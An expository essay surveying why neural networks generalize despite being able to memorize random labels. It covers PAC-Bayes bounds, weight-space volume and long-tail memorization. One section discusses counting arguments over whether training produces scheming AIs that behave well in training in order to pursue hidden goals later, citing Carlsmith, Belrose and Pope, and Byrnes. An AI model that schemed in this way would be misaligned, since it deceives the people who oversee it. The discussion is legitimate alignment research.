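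The second demonstration repeats part of the 2016 experiment with a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and the one used here tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. When it was fitted to CIFAR-10 with more and more altered labels, it made no training errors at any level, but its performance on test images declined steadily, as the small Inception's had. Wilson's example adds the mixture of correct and altered labels to the kernel results of Zhang and colleagues, along with a quantity that distinguishes the cases.

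That quantity is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior alone would have generated the training labels. We can compute it exactly for the small task of addition modulo 5. Suppose a learner puts half its prior on the 125 formulas ca + db + e and spreads the other half evenly over all 5²⁵ possible tables, so that it can fit any labels. The 15 correct training labels have a marginal likelihood of about 1/250, because one of the 125 formulas produces them and the formulas share half the prior. Fifteen random labels that match no formula have a marginal likelihood of about one in 61 billion. The learner fits both sets perfectly, but the correct labels lead it to assign almost all its probability to addition, while the random ones leave its predictions for the other ten table entries at chance.

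For both the Gaussian process and a ResNet, the marginal likelihood fell as more of the CIFAR-10 labels were altered. Because the marginal likelihood corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound, Wilson takes this as evidence that the older theory describes the 2016 random-label results. Bounds of the same kind have since given informative values for language models with billions of weights. They can become tighter as networks grow, because larger trained networks often compress to smaller files.

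Wilson lists several remaining puzzles in deep learning, including how networks learn useful representations. Wilson's case about the random-label results is strong, because the kind of bound that could distinguish training on true labels from training on random labels already existed. But such bounds gave informative values for large networks only from 2017 on, and in 2016 no one could have looked up the precise sense in which Inception is simple.

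### Simple classes and simple solutions

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the word "simple". They argue that in the classical theory, simplicity means the low capacity of a class of functions, whose members need not be simple. A small class of complicated functions has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

The newer explanations call a single solution simple because it has a small norm, is smooth or has a short description. But the length of a description depends on the code, and a solution with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. Counting parameters is no better, since the class of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual solutions to generalization the way existing theorems connect capacity to it. They conclude that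 calling these properties "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

The countable-hypothesis bound seems to be such a theorem, since it gives each solution its own limit based on the solution's description length and holds for any data distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss close relatives of it in a footnote. They argue that these bounds depend on a prior and are tight only when the solutions that fit the data happen to be compressible under that prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

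The proof supports their account of what the bound is about. It uses only two facts about the prior, neither of which involves simplicity: we fixed it before seeing the data, and its weights add up to at most 1. We could give half the prior to a very complicated table of labels and then draw 50,000 examples. If the table got them all right, the bound would limit its test error to 0.6%. That limit would be justified, because a table that predicts 50,000 labels in advance is an excellent predictor. No such table will ever match real photographs. Short programs sometimes do, but that depends on the photographs and the code and doesn't follow from the theorem.

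Still, the assumption is milder than the objection suggests. If the prior is badly chosen, the bound becomes useless but remains true. Once someone has compressed a particular network to 5,000 bits and counted its training errors, the only remaining assumption about the data is that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The classical theory has a similar limitation. It guarantees a small gap for a simple class, but a low test error also requires that the class contain a function that fits, and no theorem guarantees that either. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves describe Wilson's bound as essentially a case of structural risk minimization, the classical method of trading fit against complexity. So I think the claim that no theorem connects individual solutions to generalization is too strong.

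Their objection that these bounds don't explain generalization holds up better. A bound applies to a finished solution, and neither its formula nor its proof involves SGD. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with plain SGD from random weights and from weights fitted to random labels, reaching test accuracies of 84.8% and 56.0%, respectively. With 95% confidence, any solution with a 44-point gap between training and test accuracy needs at least 28,000 bits to describe, whatever code we fixed beforehand. The better network may have a description as short as 3,300 bits. Such a description would certify that the network generalizes, but wouldn't explain why training from ordinary random weights reaches it.

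The bound also allows solutions that generalize well to have long descriptions, though it rules out short descriptions for those that generalize badly. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, for example, carries the noise of its whole training set and still classifies new inputs almost perfectly. Their argument applies here too because the countable-hypothesis bound has a two-sided version that is only slightly looser. It follows that no code fixed in advance gives most of those classifiers a short description.

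Explaining why networks generalize therefore also requires the premise that training on real data tends to reach compressible solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to defend it. One is that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe in general and not much of an explanation. Another is that the way people collect and organize data leaves simple patterns in it. A third is that the premise may hold only in certain domains. They cite work by Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias of ReLU networks suits image classification but not tabular data. This third option seems the most promising because researchers can test it one domain at a time, though it means giving up a general principle.

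Wilson also points to the network itself, arguing that when it is large, the weight settings that fit the data and generalize take up far more of the weight space than those that fit it but don't generalize. Training would therefore have to actively work against generalization to end up at solutions that don't generalize.

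## Whether the number of memorizing solutions predicts memorization

Most functions that fit a training set do badly on new inputs. For addition modulo 5, 9,765,625 functions agree with the 15 training pairs, and only one is addition. The imbalance is much greater for images. There are 10^10,000 ways to label the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and all are compatible with a perfect fit to the training images. About 99.9% of these labelings get between 9% and 11% of the test images right. Fewer than one in 10^6,800 does as well as the small Inception in the 2016 experiment, which got 85.75% right without regularizers.

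Training on real labels usually doesn't end at a solution that does badly on new images, although by a counting argument based on such numbers, it should. Networks can represent the bad functions. By a theorem of Zhang and colleagues, a two-layer network with 122,352 weights can fit any labeling of all 60,000 training and test images together. SGD can also reach bad solutions, as Liu and colleagues showed by using it to find them on purpose. The mistake in the counting argument must therefore be the step from "most solutions are bad" to "training will probably find a bad one".

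### Functions and weight settings

Training adjusts weights, and some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. For example, suppose the earlier learner that mixed formulas and tables for addition modulo 5 has 26 weights, each a digit from 0 to 4. If the first digit is 0, the learner computes ca + db + e modulo 5, taking c, d and e from the next three digits and ignoring the other 22. Otherwise, the remaining 25 digits are a table of answers.

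Each of the 9,765,625 functions that fit the training pairs has four settings that store it as a table. Addition has another 5²² settings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, because the 22 ignored digits can take any values. If we redraw all the digits at random until the learner fits the 15 training pairs, the chance that it computes anything other than addition is about one in 61 million.

When the random labels match no formula, only the tables fit them. Each function then has exactly four settings, so the learner again performs at chance on the ten blanks.

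This learner favors formulas because we built it that way. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that ReLU networks have a similar bias. They analyzed what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which draws weights uniformly from all the settings in a fixed range that fit the training data. Suppose a small network with d layers of w units reproduces the true labels almost exactly, and the network we train has D layers of W units. With n training examples, a randomly drawn fit is then very likely to be wrong on at most a share of new inputs of the order of

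wdWD/n,

leaving out logarithmic factors.

A network with 100 units per layer has 10,000 weights between one layer and the next. To make it compute what a network with five units per layer computes, we must keep the 500 weights leading into five chosen units close to particular values. The other 9,500 weights lead into units whose outputs don't affect the result, so they can take any values. A simple function therefore fills a large volume of weight space.

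The theorem also covers wrong labels. If an adversary alters m of the n labels, the bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This can still be small if few labels are wrong, but if all of them are, m equals n and the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Even for clean data, the bound gets worse as the trained network gets wider, and the theorem assumes that a small network can explain the labels.

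### Drawing weights until they fit

Nobody can run this learning rule on a full dataset, because random weights almost never fit one. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tried it on very small datasets. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Their "guess and check" method drew every weight at random between −1 and 1 and kept the network only if it classified all the training images correctly. The networks it kept did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD. So did networks found by pattern search, another method that uses no gradients.

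The researchers explain this with the volume hypothesis, the idea that solutions that generalize well occupy more of the weight space than solutions that don't. The experiment has to be small because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. If each guess were no better than a coin flip on each image, fitting 16 images would take 65,536 guesses on average, and fitting 32 would take 4.3 billion.

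Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the original had put SGD at a disadvantage. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. The first row shows what the average would be if every labeling of the test images were equally likely.

| Method | Average test accuracy (%) |
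|---|---|
| Random labeling | 50.0 |
| Random weights that fit | 82.8 |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6 |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3 |

Starting weights as large as 1 produce large scores, so once the network gets the training labels right, the loss is close to zero, the gradients are tiny and SGD practically stops. With standard starting weights, which are smaller, SGD kept improving and ended with about a fifth as many mistakes as the random fits. The scale doesn't affect guess and check, because it doesn't change which class has the higher score.

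The 82.8% is strong evidence against counting functions, since the networks did far better than 50% without an optimizer. But counting weight settings also predicts poorly, because it underestimates how well SGD generalizes. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random weights that already fit the training images, test accuracy improved in almost every case. They conclude that only a small part of the weight-space volume that fits the data generalizes as well as the solutions SGD finds.

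Peleg and Hein also varied network size, using LeNet, an MLP and a small ResNet with up to 32 training images. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD. Randomly drawn networks that fit the training data generalized about equally well at every width, and the chance of drawing one stayed the same, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Adding layers made the random fits worse, while SGD's solutions got worse or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but note that deeper networks can do very well with more data.

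Chiang and colleagues concluded that wider networks have a larger volume of good solutions. They compared networks whose training losses were similar once the scores were divided by a product of weight norms. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest slope of the scores they found on the training and test images, the trend reversed. Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on average test accuracy because it doesn't depend on how one normalizes the loss.

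These experiments provide little evidence about training on 50,000 images. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) instead trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each fit the training set, and counted how often SGD arrived at each labeling of the test images. The results suggest that SGD finds each function roughly as often as random sampling would. Peleg and Hein object that the comparison relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

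### The volume around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can start from a trained solution and estimate how much of the weight space around it behaves the same way. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this by moving away from the trained weights in random directions and measuring how far they could go in each before the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new output probabilities reached 0.01. They used these distances to estimate the local volume, the chance that weights drawn from the network's initial distribution would land in this region.

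For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate was one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits. Storing the weights at 32 bits each takes only about 1 billion bits, so the estimate doesn't show that the model is compressible.

The true volume is probably larger than the estimate. For N weights, the volume depends on the average of rᴺ over all directions, where r is the distance to the edge of the region. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction in which the edge is 1% farther away contributes more than 10^14,000 times as much, so a sample of 100 or even 1,000 directions will almost certainly miss the ones that contribute most. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by favoring directions in which the network's behavior changes slowly. Their method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so they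 treat the results as lower bounds.

They then compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one. Both were versions of ConvNeXt with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. As in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, training rewarded the poisoned network for mistakes on an extra set of images. The poisoned network still had a low training loss but did worse on new images. Its estimated local volume was smaller than the ordinary network's, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

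The difference also appeared when the researchers measured the volume using only the correctly labeled training images, even though the two networks behaved indistinguishably on those images and the training loss could not tell them apart. But the comparison works only late in training. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the run. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation images and on the extra images also diverged strongly from each other.

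Even an exact local volume wouldn't give the probability that SGD finds a solution. The same function can occupy many separate regions, and SGD may reach some more easily than others. Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably doesn't sample solutions in exact proportion to volume. They favor a weaker hypothesis, that the chance of ending in one low-loss region rather than another is proportional to the regions' volumes. They describe their results as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but say that confirming any specific version will take more research.

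### From overfitting to scheming

In AI safety, the same kind of reasoning appears in arguments about scheming. A scheming AI behaves well in training because that helps it pursue some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument for expecting this. Models that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward, while schemers can have almost any long-term goal, because whatever they want, they have a reason to perform well until training is over. In that sense there are more schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce one.

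Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody argument that SGD should be expected to produce a network that overfits. Its premise is that networks that generalize have to implement fairly specific functions, whereas networks that overfit can do anything on new inputs, so in that sense there are more networks that overfit. Nora Belrose also co-wrote the study of local volume.

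Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data, and practically all of them give wrong answers on other problems. The network nevertheless generalized. They add that the parody implies worse results for larger networks, but in practice wider networks usually do better.

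They blame both arguments on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome unless there is reason to favor some. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A die lands on each face equally often because its makers designed it to, but it doesn't land equally often in every orientation, since it almost never comes to rest on a corner.

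The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in the explanation. This could rescue the argument about scheming if an AI had a distinct internal goal that explained its behavior. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view. They also argue that "goal" is mostly a way of describing patterns in behavior, so there are no separate internal goals to assign equal probabilities to.

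Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the counting argument. It holds that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid it. He concedes that this is "not especially principled." Belrose and Pope answer that many researchers once found the hazy argument for overfitting just as persuasive. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

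### Which things to count

Defenders of counting arguments reply that the parody counts the wrong things. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that simple functions can be produced by more weight settings, so counting the settings doesn't predict overfitting. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued similarly about programs. A simple program leaves some bits free to take any value, and a correct count must include every way of filling them. This is how the 22 ignored digits gave addition nearly all the weight in the earlier example.

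Steven Byrnes, another commenter, used this to defend the argument about scheming. He compared a program that specifies "the goal is helpfulness" with one that specifies only "the goal is" and takes the goal from whatever random bits come next. The second specification is shorter and covers far more programs, since the goal could be "aardvark", "abacus" or anything else. Counting and a preference for simplicity therefore both favor generalization over memorized answers, and an arbitrary goal over the intended one. Unlike the leftover digits in the learner for addition, which did nothing, the random bits in Byrnes's example determine the goal. The system still performs well in training if it is capable enough to scheme.

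One reader called the parallel with overfitting important and underappreciated and grudgingly scored the essay +9, then lowered the score to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment.

Byrnes's argument assumes that the system can already plan ahead and deceive, and it depends on which kind of simplicity training favors. A scheming program may be short but need more computation, because it has to track both the truth and the story it tells. Byrnes accepts this as evidence against scheming, though possibly very weak.

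Belrose and Pope had already objected to simplicity arguments. They argued that if "simple" means having a short description in a code that gives likely hypotheses short names, then calling schemers simple only restates that they are likely. They also offered another parody: a network that returns a constant outside the training set is simpler than one that generalizes, so SGD should prefer it. This parody is weaker than the first because the network must still give the right answers on the training set. It therefore needs a way to recognize those inputs and treat them differently, which makes its description longer.

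*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random chord of a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on that circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole disk. "Random" has no definite meaning until we say how we choose the chord. Similarly, the share of AI systems with dangerous goals depends on whether we count goals, programs or weight settings.

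A commenter answered that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space one might choose. The post's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution often produces legs. The author still grants that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works.

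The random-label results show that SGD can find weights that fit arbitrary labels, so when networks trained on real labels generalize, something favors those solutions over others that training could reach. Any argument about overfitting or scheming therefore fails if it infers the likely result of training from the number of functions alone. The results don't refute arguments about weight settings or programs, but those arguments need evidence about which settings or programs training favors.

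The results do not show which of two compact solutions a network will learn. Random labels have no rule to find, and on real labels the memorizing solution has to store many separate answers. A schemer, by contrast, would have a compact way of producing the right answers in training and on ordinary test examples. The experiment with a single image of a "7" is closer to this case, because both candidate functions were simple and the number of layers determined which one a convolutional network learned.

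The failure of the counting argument also doesn't justify a probability of scheming as low as 0.1%. It removes one reason to expect scheming, but a figure that low requires evidence that training is biased against it. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some, arguing for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. Researchers would have to test this claim about the biases of training on systems capable of scheming.

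A preference for simple solutions can both help and hurt. In a 2023 study by Langosco and colleagues, which a commenter on the essay cites, a game-playing AI learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI still went right, because it had learned a simple rule that was not the intended one. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. Byrnes replied that such an AI is far from capable of scheming. A capable schemer could give the right answers on the added examples too, so they might not correct its goal.

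## Rare examples: when fitting real labels requires memorization

A network that has learned addition modulo 5 doesn't need to memorize any answers, whereas one trained on photographs may have to memorize some labels. Most training pictures of birds resemble many others, but a few are unusual, such as a penguin seen from behind. If no other training picture looks like this one, the network can't infer its label from the rest of the data and can get it right only by memorizing it.

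Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that learners often have to memorize the labels of rare examples, including many labels that turn out to be useless, to reach the lowest possible test error. On the classical view, by contrast, a learner should ignore a rare example, because fitting it makes the model more complicated for the sake of one label.

### The cost of not fitting rare examples

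Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of subgroups, such as photos of one bird species taken from one angle. In the simplest version, all examples in a subgroup have the same label, and a learner can't work out that label from other subgroups.

Suppose there are two equally likely labels and 1,000 training examples. Half the data come from 500 uncommon subgroups, each with a frequency of one in 1,000, and the other half come from 500,000 very rare subgroups, each with a frequency of one in a million. (This is one of Feldman's cases with numbers filled in.) On average, about 684 training examples will be singletons, meaning the only example from their subgroup. About 184 of these come from uncommon subgroups and 500 from very rare ones.

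One learner memorizes the singletons and another guesses on them. Both guess on subgroups they have never seen.

| Learner | Training error | Test error | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes singletons | 0% | 34.2% | 34.2 points |
| Guesses on singletons | 34.2% | 43.4% | 9.2 points |

Nearly all of the improvement in test error comes from the 184 uncommon singletons. Memorizing the other 500 lowers the test error by only 0.025 points, so a learner that recognized them could skip them. But the learner can't tell from a single example how common its subgroup is, so it has to memorize all 684 to get the benefit of the 184.

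The learner with the lower test error has by far the larger generalization gap. Feldman points out that the usual bounds on the gap are therefore a poor guide to how much to memorize in this case. A bound that assumes nothing about subgroup frequencies has to hold even if every singleton comes from a very rare subgroup, so a learner that relied on it would fit no singletons.

The general result covers any set of frequencies. Each singleton that the learner gets wrong raises its expected test error above the lowest possible by at least

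τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where n is the number of training examples and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. The chance that a subgroup appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subgroups that appeared once. In the example it is about 0.00027.

Feldman also computes τ₁ for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and misclassifying one adds about 0.47/n to the expected test error. If there are ten classes and the learner guesses on all the singletons, its test error is about 7 points above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

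The benefit of memorization almost disappears when no subgroups have frequencies near 1/n. If we replace the 500 uncommon subgroups with 50 that each have a frequency of one in 100, each new subgroup will appear about ten times. Nearly all singletons then come from very rare subgroups, and memorizing them lowers the test error by less than 0.04 points.

Wrong labels don't change the conclusion as long as the observed label is still the most likely one. If each label in the example had a 10% chance of being wrong, memorizing the singletons would still lower the test error by about 7.4 points. When a subgroup has many examples, the learner can infer the correct label from the other examples, and memorizing a wrong label may do harm.

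With real photographs, a network will almost never be tested on an exact copy of a training image, so we could change its answers on the training images alone without changing its test error. The argument therefore needs the assumption that learning one picture's label also changes the answers on similar pictures. Feldman proves this for certain linear classifiers and considers it likely for deep networks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far theoretical results of this kind extend to typical datasets.

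### Memorization and influence scores

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on image classifiers. (Zhang had also led the 2016 experiment.) They used two scores:

- The *memorization score* of a training example is the chance that the network labels it correctly when it is in the training set, minus the chance when it is left out.
- The *influence score* of a training example on a test example is the same difference, measured on the test example.

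In expectation, the average memorization score over a training set equals the generalization gap, so a classifier with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy must have an average score of about 0.25.

Leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. About 2,800 networks trained on any given image and about 1,200 did not, so the same networks could be used to score every image.

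Suppose 99% of the networks trained on an unusual picture of a bee label it correctly (2,772 of 2,800), but only 19% of the other networks do (228 of 1,200). The picture's memorization score is the difference, 0.80. If the same two groups label a similar test picture correctly 70% and 40% of the time, the influence score is 0.30, so memorizing the first picture helps with the second. A mislabeled picture could have an equally high memorization score without helping on any test picture.

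Of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, 18,099 had memorization scores above 0.25. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had scores of at least 0.3. Images with scores near 1 were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled examples, as expected from Feldman's argument.

The researchers then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence score of at least 0.15 on the test image.

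| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing the most memorized 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images therefore contributed somewhat more to test accuracy than average. Most images in a random sample are easy ones that the network can do without.

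On CIFAR-100, the researchers removed only the training images in the high-influence pairs, at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. That large drop was expected, because the researchers had chosen the training images for their influence on those test images. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test images hardly changed, which is more informative. Each removed image had helped mainly with one or a few test images, much as an example of a rare subgroup should.

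Some of this benefit is an artifact of how the data was collected. Pairs with influence scores above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. But over 80% of the scores were below 0.4, and the images in those pairs looked very similar but usually did not come from the same series.

As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its lower layers fixed, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had memorization scores above 0.25. The fixed layers had already trained on every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer removed little of its effect. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorization happens below the last layer.

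### Later estimates and objections

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the removal experiment on CIFAR-10 and several text tasks with a different memorization score and found a similar effect. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) re-estimated Feldman and Zhang's scores and found that they rise with the number of classes. This may be because more classes make it harder to predict an image's label from the other images.

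However, *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) reports that the score misses duplicated images. If a mislabeled picture appears twice, a network trained without one copy can still learn the wrong label from the other, so both copies get low scores. The long-tail argument applies to such pairs too. In the example with 1,000 training examples, a subgroup that appears twice is almost certainly one of the uncommon ones, so failing to fit it adds nearly four times as much expected error as failing to fit one that appears once.

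Arpit and colleagues found that dropout hindered fitting random labels much more than real ones, but their networks must still have memorized many real labels. Feldman points out that almost all the regularized networks fit nearly all of the real training labels, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. A gap that large requires memorization, so the dropout results don't show that memorization is unnecessary.

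Feldman also cites results for differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the network. Private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN. It usually also adds noise to the weight updates, so limited memorization may not explain the whole drop. Feldman and Zhang warn that any technique that limits memorization, including compressing a network, will tend to harm under-represented groups most.

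Memorizing a rare example may also help with examples outside its own subgroup. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can combine rare features it has memorized separately. But memorization can also allow a network to keep a bad rule. Suppose most training pictures of boats show water. A network can learn to answer "boat" whenever it detects water, and memorize the few boats on trailers. Its training loss is then close to zero, so further training does little to teach it what boats look like. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues analyze this situation in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) and propose using predictions on held-out examples to detect and correct it.

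### Penalizing memorization during training

Removing an example takes away everything a network could learn from it, so the removal experiments don't show what happens when a network trains on an example without memorizing it. Becker, Konrad and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They gave every training image a second label, drawn at random and kept fixed, and added a small extra layer, or head, that tries to predict the random label from the network's activations. The random labels affect only the head's weights, so the rest of the network trains on the correct labels as usual.

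On ImageNet with 100,000 possible random labels, a head on the last layer of a trained vision transformer eventually reached about 70% accuracy. A head on the untrained network could not learn the labels. Heads on earlier layers of the trained network did worse, and a head on the first layer had nearly zero accuracy.

High accuracy means that the activations differ enough between training images for a single layer to assign each image an arbitrary label. It doesn't necessarily mean that the network memorized those images, since it might also distinguish images it has never trained on. Accuracy also depends on the head, because a head with too few outputs can't learn the labels even if the activations contain enough information.

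On CIFAR-100, accuracy for individual images was stable across repeated estimates but had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores. Becker and colleagues argue that those scores really measure how well a network generalizes to an image from the rest of the data. That description is fair, and it makes the scores suitable for the long-tail argument, which concerns labels that the other examples don't predict.

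The researchers then penalized the network when the head succeeded. If the head gives the correct random label a probability of p, the penalty is −log(1 − p), and it changes only the layers below the head. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reward success, but describes it as a penalty.) The effect on test accuracy depended on the data:

- On ImageNet, it rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, while training accuracy fell.
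- On CIFAR-100, it fell, while training accuracy stayed the same. This happened with both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.
- On smaller parts of ImageNet, the penalty no longer helped.
- On ImageNet with some wrong labels, it helped substantially.

When the researchers drew new random labels on every pass, the penalty did not improve test accuracy on ImageNet. The improvement therefore depended on labels that the head could memorize.

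Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps when a dataset has too few examples of a class to show what they have in common. On a version of ImageNet with classes of deliberately uneven size, the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. This supports the long-tail argument, though the penalty was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on the full dataset. Near-duplicates in the test set explain part of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100, since the penalty reduced accuracy less on a version without them.

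The improvement on ImageNet seems to conflict with Feldman and Zhang's finding that memorized ImageNet images are useful. But the two measures are almost unrelated on CIFAR-100, so it may be possible to prevent the head from predicting a network's random labels while the network still memorizes the correct labels of rare images. Penalizing the last layer also made random labels easier to predict from several earlier layers. Penalizing all 12 layers suppressed the random labels everywhere but did not improve test accuracy. The original improvement may therefore have come from moving image-specific information to earlier layers instead of eliminating it.

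### Learning a rule and its exceptions

In the long-tail argument, memorization is useful because it lowers test error. Some tasks require memorized answers for their own sake. A rule turns "jump" into "jumped", but no rule turns "go" into "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyzed a mathematically solvable task in which a learner has to both learn a rule and memorize exceptions.

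Each input x is a list of d random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. With probability 1 − ε, its label is the sign of w⋆·x, where w⋆ is a hidden list of weights. Otherwise the label is a coin flip, which the paper calls a fact. The learner doesn't know which labels are facts. The paper defines two errors:

- *Memorization error* is the share of facts that the learner gets wrong when it sees the same inputs again.
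- *Generalization error* is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the rule.

The training data are the same as if a share ε/2 of the labels were wrong, much as in the 2016 experiments with partly corrupted labels. But here the learner is scored as correct when it reproduces the random labels.

A linear classifier can't have low error on both the rule and the facts. If its weights match the rule exactly, it gets half the facts wrong, and adjusting the weights to fit the facts moves them away from the rule.

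Kernel methods, which make predictions from the similarity K between inputs, can do better. Let ρ be the inner product of two inputs divided by d. When d is large, ρ is close to 0 for two different inputs and close to 1 for an input compared with itself. Only two properties of the kernel then matter:

μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0).

The fitted function behaves like a linear classifier plus a narrow spike at each training input. The strength of the linear part depends on μ₁, and the strength of the spikes depends on μ⋆. Suppose the linear part gives a score of −0.6 to a fact whose label is +1. A spike of 1.6 at that input raises the score to +1, and new inputs are too far away to be affected.

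For squared error with a penalty of strength λ on the weights, the lowest generalization error requires

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁²(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

If 10% of the labels are facts, the factor in parentheses is about 0.94. A kernel with μ⋆² = 0.94μ₁² therefore needs almost no penalty, memorizes every fact, and learns the rule as well as any kernel can with this loss. If the spikes are weaker, the penalty λ has to compensate, and the learner misses some of the facts. If they are stronger, the learner memorizes every fact but learns the rule less well.

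When 10% of the training examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per input coordinate, the lowest generalization error a kernel can reach with squared loss is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner. A linear classifier can also reach 20.8%, but not while memorizing the facts. With hinge loss, another common loss for classifiers, no kernel both reaches the lowest generalization error and memorizes every fact, though some come close.

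The gap between kernels and the best possible learner widens as the data grow. With 100 times as much data, a kernel's generalization error under squared loss falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, while the best possible learner's falls to about a hundredth. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can match the best learner's rate and still memorize the facts.

They also tested convolutional networks on a CIFAR-10 version of the task. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 pictures of automobiles with random labels. After training each network, they froze everything except the last layer and refit that layer with penalties of different strengths. With random, untrained features, the refit layer that classified new cats and dogs most accurately got a substantial fraction of the automobile labels wrong. With features from a trained four-layer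 network, the most accurate refit layer still got every automobile label right.

This shows that a trained network can retain both a rule and a set of arbitrary labels, but the task is easier than the mathematical version. The network can recognize that a picture shows a car, so it can handle the arbitrarily labeled cars separately from the cats and dogs. In the mathematical model, nothing in an input indicates whether its label follows the rule.

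## Measuring and removing memorized data in vision and language models

Language models memorize whole passages as well as labels. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from just the book's opening words, according to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. These models also write sentences that are not in their training data. Researchers have used random data to measure how much a transformer can memorize, and random labels to test whether they can remove memorized data from its weights while keeping its other abilities.

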